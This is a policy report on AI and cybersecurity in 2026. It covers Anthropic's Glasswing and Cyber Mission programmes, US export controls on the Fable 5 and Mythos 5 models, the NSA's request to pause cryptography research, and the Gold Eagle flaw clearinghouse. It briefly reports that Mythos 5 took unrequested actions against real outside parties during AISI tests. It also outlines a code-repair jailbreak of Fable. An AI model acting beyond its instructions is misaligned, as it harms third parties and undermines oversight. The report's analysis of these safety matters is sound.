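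Choosing partners by the number of people at risk favours large suppliers almost by definition, and all eleven launch partners were American. Anthropic replies that the partners' software is used everywhere, so repairing it protects billions of other people. This is a good answer for shared products, since a school in Kenya gets the fix for a Firefox flaw as soon as it installs the update. But the scheme does nothing for software that a small firm wrote for itself, or for controllers left open to the internet, like those that attackers targeted at American water utilities in July.

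SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Project Glasswing already had participants from more than a dozen countries, and Hale (2026) reported that BT became the first British company to join publicly that month. But foreign participants' access depended on the US government as well as Anthropic, since a US export-control directive in June suspended all use of the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.

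OpenAI was less selective than Anthropic. A week after the Glasswing launch, it said it would open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since moved in the same direction through its Cyber Verification Program, which began in the spring. The models it sells to everyone have filters that block most cyber work, and the programme relaxes them for security professionals with a legitimate need, such as testing a client's network with permission.

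In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access (a red team attacks an organisation's systems, with its consent, to find weaknesses) and Specialized Access, to which the Glasswing members are moving. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, while organisations on Anthropic's enterprise or developer services can apply for any tier. An individual maintainer can therefore apply to use a better model than the one that only about 50 organisations had in April.

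Wider access addresses much of the complaint about favouritism but makes vetting more important. Although vetting can keep out dishonest users, it cannot ensure that the model acts as instructed. During AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 took unrequested actions against real outside parties.

### Handing over the patch but not the model

In August, Anthropic found another way to widen access. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when users talk to the model directly and can steer it towards harm, and much lower when they receive only a particular result, such as a patch or a security alert.

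Claude Security now lets customers use Mythos 5 to scan code without being able to send it requests, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. A customer selects a body of code, Mythos scans it in the background, and the customer receives a list of findings, each with the type of flaw, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The customer then applies the fixes with whichever ordinary Claude models their organisation already uses, and a person has to approve every patch. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products on the same principle. A hospital's monitoring service, for instance, could use it to produce alerts without giving the hospital access to the model.

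This reduces the danger but does not remove it. An attacker can learn where to look from a description of a flaw and its fix, just as from a published patch. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but a criminal with a business account could try submitting a copy of a popular free library. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures against abuse, and the arrangement is safe only if they work. Turning a finding into an attack still takes skill that direct access to the model would have supplied.

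On the same day, 21 August, Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. The Next Web (2026) linked the fund to patching's failure to keep pace with Glasswing's discoveries. The grants are for organisations that patch live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or redesign software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Rewriting old code in a language that prevents memory errors, for example, is expensive but would remove many flaws that nobody has found yet.

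Anthropic said it would start with a few large pilot grants and name the first recipients "in the coming weeks". Its *Security* news page listed no announcement of recipients by 2 December, more than three months later. Without names or amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether the grants are reaching understaffed projects or organisations that were already well equipped. Projects also cannot use grants made in credits to hire maintainers.

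### The Cyber Mission

When Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, it acknowledged that with Glasswing "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Partners had found many vulnerabilities, but checking and repairing them remained hard. Anthropic had been moving towards this conclusion for months. In April it mostly paid for searching for vulnerabilities. In May it began working with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort bug reports, and in June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Patching was the first aim of its August fund.

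Through the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, one half of the Cyber Mission, Anthropic supplies models, threat research and on-site engineers to companies that already protect operational technology. The eleven founding partners are the consultancies Deloitte, PwC, Accenture and Booz Allen Hamilton, the security companies Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Insane Cyber, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the equipment makers Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. Anthropic wants to learn which methods are practical with this small group before it expands the programme. It said, "Critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

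Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes earlier work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In summer 2025, researchers there used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-enact attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. When one of the tools they had given Claude failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known method. The researchers estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours with Claude instead of several weeks. Defenders who can replay an attack this quickly can change their defences and test them again the same day.

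But replaying an attack does not fix the flaw it exploits, and operators often cannot stop a plant to install a patch. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that it was unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without disrupting a utility's service. Anthropic also had not said whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for the computing. If the partners pay, they will presumably pass the cost on to their customers, and a rural water utility may already be unable to afford to hire any of these firms. It might get help from its state instead. Anthropic began a programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June, and says it has given models and technical support to more than half of US states.

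### Reports that nobody has checked

OSS Scanner, the other half of the Cyber Mission, gives open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Maintainers get a report on each suspected flaw with a way to reproduce it and, where possible, a proposed patch. The reports go out without human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had managed to review only about 6,000, and that some large projects had asked for everything the model had found, checked or not.

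This speeds up reporting but shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, who were already short of time. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a different approach in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. In a pilot, GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, whose maintainers never saw the other findings.

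Early results for OSS Scanner are better than feared. Professional testers examined 97 findings, across 48 projects, that an early version had rated high or critical. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was wrong. A maintainer would have wasted effort on about one report in eight. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even without review. A report that includes a working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can confirm it at once.

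Even accurate reports take time to act on, and 97 findings is a small sample. Anthropic warns that reports may exaggerate severity or misjudge what a project is supposed to defend against. It caps its liability at $1,000, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

The terms protect maintainers from much of the burden. Projects have to apply, can tell the scanner what to look for, and can pause the reports or leave. An unchecked finding doesn't start a 90-day countdown to publication, although one may begin if Anthropic later validates the flaw. Anthropic also says the service is for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. That condition is sensible, but it excludes the projects that worry people most, widely used libraries maintained by a single overstretched volunteer. These projects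 need somebody to write the patches, and the Defender Advantage Fund might pay for that if its money goes to the right recipients.

### What Anthropic gets out of it

The trade publication ERP Today, in *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, described Glasswing as a commercial moat and part of Anthropic's pitch to investors for its public share offering. This view is easy to support, since the credits can only be spent on Anthropic's models and partners who build their security work around Mythos will find it awkward to switch. Every flaw the partners announce is also evidence that the product works, and saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for it.

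The project benefits Anthropic commercially, but it has also led to flaws being repaired. Anthropic gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling Mythos widely in April, and it publishes an unflattering dashboard on which 88% of the flaws it has reported have no known patch. Its claims about the model also have outside support, since AISI tested the model and Mozilla shipped the repairs.

It is a better reason to doubt that Anthropic should decide alone who gets help. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. It has since supported joint efforts such as Akrites, which coordinates open-source repairs, but it still chooses who may use Mythos and who gets its credits.

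### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Some rivals were quicker. OpenAI had already released a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security research in May. By July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, had also finished AISI's simulated company network, though less often than the April version of Mythos. On that test at least, it had come fairly close to Mythos in little more than three months.

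Older models may also have been more useful than the launch implied. The security company depthfirst reported that its system found 12 more flaws in FFmpeg using previous-generation models and about $1,000 of computing, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic reported spending. It argues that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The company sells such software, and finding 12 different flaws does not prove that the older models could have found the ones Mythos did. Still, attackers can build such systems too, so withholding one model gave less protection than it might seem.

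A head start of a few months helps organisations that can fix flaws and distribute the fixes quickly. Mozilla, which had its own engineers, its own code and a browser that updates itself, fixed 271 flaws within weeks. Open-source volunteers had the same head start, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them still have no known patch.

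## US government control over access to cyber-capable models

In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. By July, US officials had made Anthropic withdraw two newer models for almost three weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of one of its models. They used an executive order under which companies cooperate voluntarily and an export-control letter that Anthropic had to obey.

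### The order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign the order in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing at the last minute, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft.

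The lobbying firm BGR Group, in *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences between the draft executive order and the signed version. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. Trump also added the secretary of commerce to the list of officials to consult.

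Much of the White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with defensive measures, including a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3, on access to models, gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

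In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public could wait much longer, although summaries of the order often describe the period as 30 days before release.

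The tests measure only cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would not be covered. Because the tests are classified, a company cannot run them itself and has to ask where its model stands.

Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only the powers that officials can derive from section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without contradicting the order, and the developer could not rely on section 3(c) in court. Ten days later, Commerce restricted two models.

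### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to stop any foreign national from using Claude Fable 5, a commercial model with strong filters against cyber misuse, or Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody.

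The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

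This is one side's account of evidence that the government presented only verbally. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Anthropic has some outside support from a security researcher, quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, who reviewed the findings and said that the people who produced them had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

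That may be true, but an attacker could ask the same questions. A model has to find the flaws in code before it can fix them, so a filter that lets defenders do this also lets through an attacker who claims to be repairing the code. Officials might reasonably have worried that a trick that got Fable to find minor flaws would, with more effort, get it to find serious ones. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis acknowledges that the control may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or may have been misguided or disproportionate.

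Anthropic replied that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release one. The company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would find one, so it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks and shut them down.

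The comparison with GPT-5.5 is Anthropic's best argument. If that rival model could find the same flaws, attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over military use of Claude, and one commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened of the model. The government's later request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 shows that its concern extended beyond Anthropic, though officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly.

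### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department sends such letters fairly regularly about chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

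Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. One regulation that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce did not explain in the letter how this applied to users in Canada or France, or which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a better-fitting statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

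It is less clear that anyone had exported anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users only send requests over the internet and get answers. They never receive its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

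Commerce would probably reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to many questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release.

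*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more favourable to Commerce, calling its authority plausible but the facts murky. Rozenshtein has also suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build something the rules already restrict. That theory might justify blocking those answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

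The Commerce Department might have had a stronger legal basis if model weights had been on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have added them, but the department rescinded it under Trump in May 2025. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the directive eight days later.

### Defenders who lost access

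The models were unavailable for 19 days. The directive came ten days after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank in Washington, argues that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks hurt cyber defenders. It adds that the episode angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar case and calls the shutdown reckless.

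None of these critics estimates how many repairs the shutdown delayed, but the direct damage was probably modest. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners with access to Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. Discovery was also already far ahead of repair, so a 19-day pause in searching would have had little effect on how many flaws got fixed. The shutdown would have mattered more to a team that was using one of the affected models to write or test a patch at the time.

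The damage to trust could last longer. A hospital in Germany now knows it can lose its best security tool on a Friday evening because of a dispute between an American company and a US government department. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the two sides settled the dispute through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the ban or what had satisfied the government. It warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses if disclosing them leads to a recall. This would undermine the June order, whose framework works only if developers choose to show the government their models.

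### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with what it called "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want such arrangements to become the long-term norm, but thought that cooperating was the best route to a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

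Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the partner list. OpenAI's wording suggests that it chose the partners and informed officials, while RANE, a risk-analysis company, wrote that the government had vetted them. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a mid-July CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

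### Licensing by another name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. He makes this argument more fully in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), his October article for the legal publication Lawfare, focuses on how little the public knows about the system.

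Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But officials now set the standard that a model must meet, and influence who gets it early and when the public gets it. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6. Conner therefore sees the export controls as an implicit threat behind every later request. He also worries that an administration could secretly favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election.

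People on the right have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, says its author predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would establish involuntary preapproval, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

However, a Just Security article about the order points out that Trump made its main provisions voluntary and could not lawfully have made them mandatory. A president needs a statute to require a licence, and the order cites none. If officials tried to impose a permit system without a plausible legal basis, the courts would quickly stop them. The two public cases also ended with the models on sale, GPT-5.6 after less than two weeks.

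This reading of the order is sound, but it gives developers little protection in practice. The Commerce Department relied on an export-control statute instead of the order, and a court can act only after someone sues. Having its newest products unavailable for nineteen days can harm a company, and a lawsuit usually takes longer than that. Conner is right that it is hard to refuse a request from officials who have recently used such a power.

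"Licensing" may even be too generous a word, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the rules, knows roughly how long a decision will take and can appeal. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. De Mooy (2026) asked for basic details that month in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models.

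Most of the critics want the government to keep the power to stop a release. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night the government acted against its models.

### Senator Warner's claim about the NSA

In the most alarming account of what Mythos can do, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who helps oversee the intelligence agencies, said the model broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. If accurate, his claim would help explain why the NSA has such a large role in deciding which models are dangerous. But no such test appears in the June order, and the dispute over the June directive was about a jailbreak of Fable, not a break-in at the NSA.

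The claim calls for caution. Governments keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so an outsider could not just use Mythos to attack them from the internet. Somebody would have had to place the model inside or give it a route in, as Britain's AI Security Institute does when it starts a model inside a simulated company network. "Broke into" could also mean anything from reading one restricted file to taking full control, and how serious the breach was depends heavily on whether anyone was trying to stop the model. An authorised test that began on the inside would be worrying evidence about the NSA's internal defences, but much weaker evidence about whether a foreign attacker with the same model could get in.

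### The request to pause cryptography research

In December the argument moved from who may use a finished model to what a company may investigate, in this case cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves that a website or a payment is genuine. A weakness in cryptography is harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw, which maintainers can fix by patching one program. If the mathematics behind a widely used method fails, everyone who relies on it has to switch to another.

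Governments and companies had already begun such a switch, to methods known as post-quantum cryptography, because future quantum computers could break much of today's encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They had also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack works only when the cipher scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real AES does. Neither result affected any system in use.

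The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography. The world is still choosing its new cryptographic methods, so it would benefit from learning now which ones are weak, unless AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems these methods depend on.

The autumn discoveries were more serious because they concerned cryptography that people already use. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current methods, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic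 and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could both be true, because a weakness can seriously endanger secrets that must be kept for decades even if criminals cannot use it this year.

The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with it. The NSA had reportedly made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major encryption method.

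The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that did not mention a pause. They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several more years. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They did not say which forms of encryption are affected, so outsiders cannot check how serious the problem is.

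*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had made similar but lesser progress. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei also confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The NSA has since disputed these reports and says it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, so its exact terms remain in dispute.

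VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, Fable and GPT-5.6 were only the cases that became public, and Conner's description is closer to the truth about licensing than the White House's denial. VandeHei nevertheless thinks the government handled the encryption problem sensibly.

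Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued against slowing down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) contends that cryptography becomes stronger when people try to break it, and that researchers should disclose their findings with care but cannot assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the findings show that current encryption is failing, but they do make it more urgent to adopt post-quantum methods and build systems that can easily switch methods. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as co-founder of the encryption company Duality Technologies, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

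The joint statement gives some support to the argument against pausing research. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same, and a pause by US companies would not bind laboratories in China. Officials have a stronger case for keeping the methods secret than for a pause. Anyone who stole a method could use it against everyone who had not yet replaced their vulnerable systems, which takes years. Secrecy reduces that danger, while continued research helps defenders decide which systems to replace first.

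## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws

In his 2 June order setting up early government access to frontier models, President Trump also gave federal agencies several defensive tasks. The most ambitious was to form a clearinghouse that would collect software flaws found with AI and get them fixed. Some members of Congress had already been pressing for something similar. In May, the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) sent Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, a letter asking him to work with industry on a plan to handle large numbers of AI-generated flaw reports and give trusted defenders more access to AI tools.

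### The defensive half of the June order

The White House divided the work among six bodies.

| Who | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending intelligence, military and classified systems | 30 days |
| Department of War | Give priority to defending its own systems | 30 days |
| CISA | Issue directives and guidance, expand programmes for AI-enabled defence, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools | 30 days |
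| Treasury | Form the clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Determine whether any federal grants have money for applicants developing AI flaw detection | 30 days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government | 60 days |

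The order provides no money for any of this. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and Trump made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". The instructions on military and classified systems require only "appropriate and expeditious action", which is too vague for an outsider to check.

CISA's part had a more visible effect. It issued the directive that ranks flaws by risk and gives civilian agencies three days to deal with the worst. As part of the same change, it ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). In late October, when attackers were exploiting critical flaws in the programming language PHP, CISA gave agencies only until that Thursday to install the patches (Federal News Network, 2026, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*).

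An agency with a fixed number of technicians can meet a tighter deadline for one flaw only by leaving another until later. The directive at least tells agencies which flaws to leave. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) summarised a debate among experts in May, before the directive. Most agreed that many patches would have to be installed faster, but many doubted that deadlines alone would achieve this, and some thought deadlines could slow repairs in certain cases. The fall in repair rates that Verizon measured in 2025 supports these doubts, though it was not limited to federal agencies.

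CISA's directives generally do not bind private companies, so it can only offer help to most infrastructure operators. Trump told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations are sensible choices, but he set no budget and no target for how many CISA should reach. Some states are organising their own help. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August to find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

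The grant review targets the wrong part of the problem. OMB had to look for money that could go to people developing AI tools to detect flaws, but flaws were already being found faster than they were repaired when Trump signed the order. Better detectors would help defenders who cannot get a frontier model. Without matching money for patches, they would also add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. OMB did not have to spend anything or publish what it found.

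Hiring would address the shortage more directly. New specialists could test and install patches inside government, but they would do little to help volunteers who maintain software libraries in their spare time. Trump did not set a number for these hires either.

### How a flaw passes through the clearinghouse

The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline for forming it. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source organisations and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted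 that officials had not named the voluntary participants or said which agency would oversee daily operations.

Officials have described the process piecemeal. A White House official said Gold Eagle would use Mythos. Suppose five banks scan their software with it and each finds the missing length check in the image library from the start of this report.

Gold Eagle is supposed to "deconflict" scanning by telling participants what others are already searching, so ideally some of the banks would have searched something else. If all five do send reports, software collects them, tests whether the flaw is real and merges the duplicates. ExecutiveGov lists these functions in its account of CISA's August description. A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent the flaw is and works on a fix. The library's maintainer receives one checked report instead of five unchecked ones,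 and hospitals, agencies and other users should hear about the patch once it exists.

When Gold Eagle launched, it was already receiving and checking software flaws, but its administrators were still building a way to distribute the details without leaking them.

Gold Eagle relied on an existing platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), to deal with the maintainer. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled flaw reports, built VINCE in 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. A person who finds a flaw fills in a form and gets a tracking number. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains that the report stays "pending" while coordinators decide whether to take the case, and that they may send the reporter questions first. Reporters can stay anonymous, although CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns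 that this limits their part in the discussion.

Once coordinators accept a case, they contact the software's maker, who can log in to read the report and judge whether it is accurate. CERT/CC generally aims to publish the details 45 days after its first attempt at contact, half the 90 days common elsewhere. That is not much time for a volunteer with a long queue. CERT/CC will negotiate the deadline, and it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

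Gold Eagle was meant to sort the large volume of AI reports before CERT/CC's staff saw them. Paul Ruggiero, of the Carnegie Mellon institute that includes CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports. People making ordinary reports were to keep using VINCE directly.

This arrangement changed within about two months. On 17 September CISA launched its own replacement, VINCE-NT, and took over ownership and management from Carnegie Mellon, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). VINCE-NT has a simpler form, better tools for ranking reports and some automation for writing CISA's public notices. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* still accepts reports through the old site, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT. Gold Eagle's cases presumably go there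 too, because CISA now manages all its casework on VINCE-NT.

A single government-run platform should make it clearer who is responsible for a case, but it also gives CISA more work and makes it responsible for guarding the database. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, asked the agency about its security improvements and use of automation but got no reply before publication.

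### No published results and no new money

The government appears not to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many patches it has delivered. The White House (2026) launch statement promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no numbers. Anthropic's public dashboard does show how many reports have led to a patch.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has worked on flaw disclosure for decades, urged the government in August to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". If Gold Eagle works, the time between the first report of a serious flaw and the installation of its patch should fall, so the baseline needs to include how long this took before Gold Eagle, not just the number of reports.

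The White House also said that the participants had built Gold Eagle with "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". It announced no new money, so the departments have to run the clearinghouse with their existing budgets and staff. CISA has the most experience of this work in government, but it was poorly prepared to take on more.

In a letter published in May, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer complained that CISA had been without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump's second term began, and that Trump had not named a candidate. An acting director, Nick Andersen, was still in charge in August, when he called for "ruthless prioritization" of flaws. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, argued that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trump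 then severely weakened the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild those relationships instead of creating something new.

Without staff numbers, it is hard to tell how much hiring more CISA employees would shorten the delay in repairs. But the lost partnerships matter either way, because a warning about a pump controller is useful only if somebody at the water utility receives it and trusts the sender, and those relationships take years to build.

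The government has also cut support for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the main channel for passing warnings about attacks to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. DHS stopped funding the centre on 30 September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments*. Eight months later, Trump ordered CISA, which is part of DHS, to help state and local authorities get better tools, but the order did not restore the centre's federal funding. The centre still exists and has a pilot scheme with OpenAI.

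### Whether coordination speeds up repair

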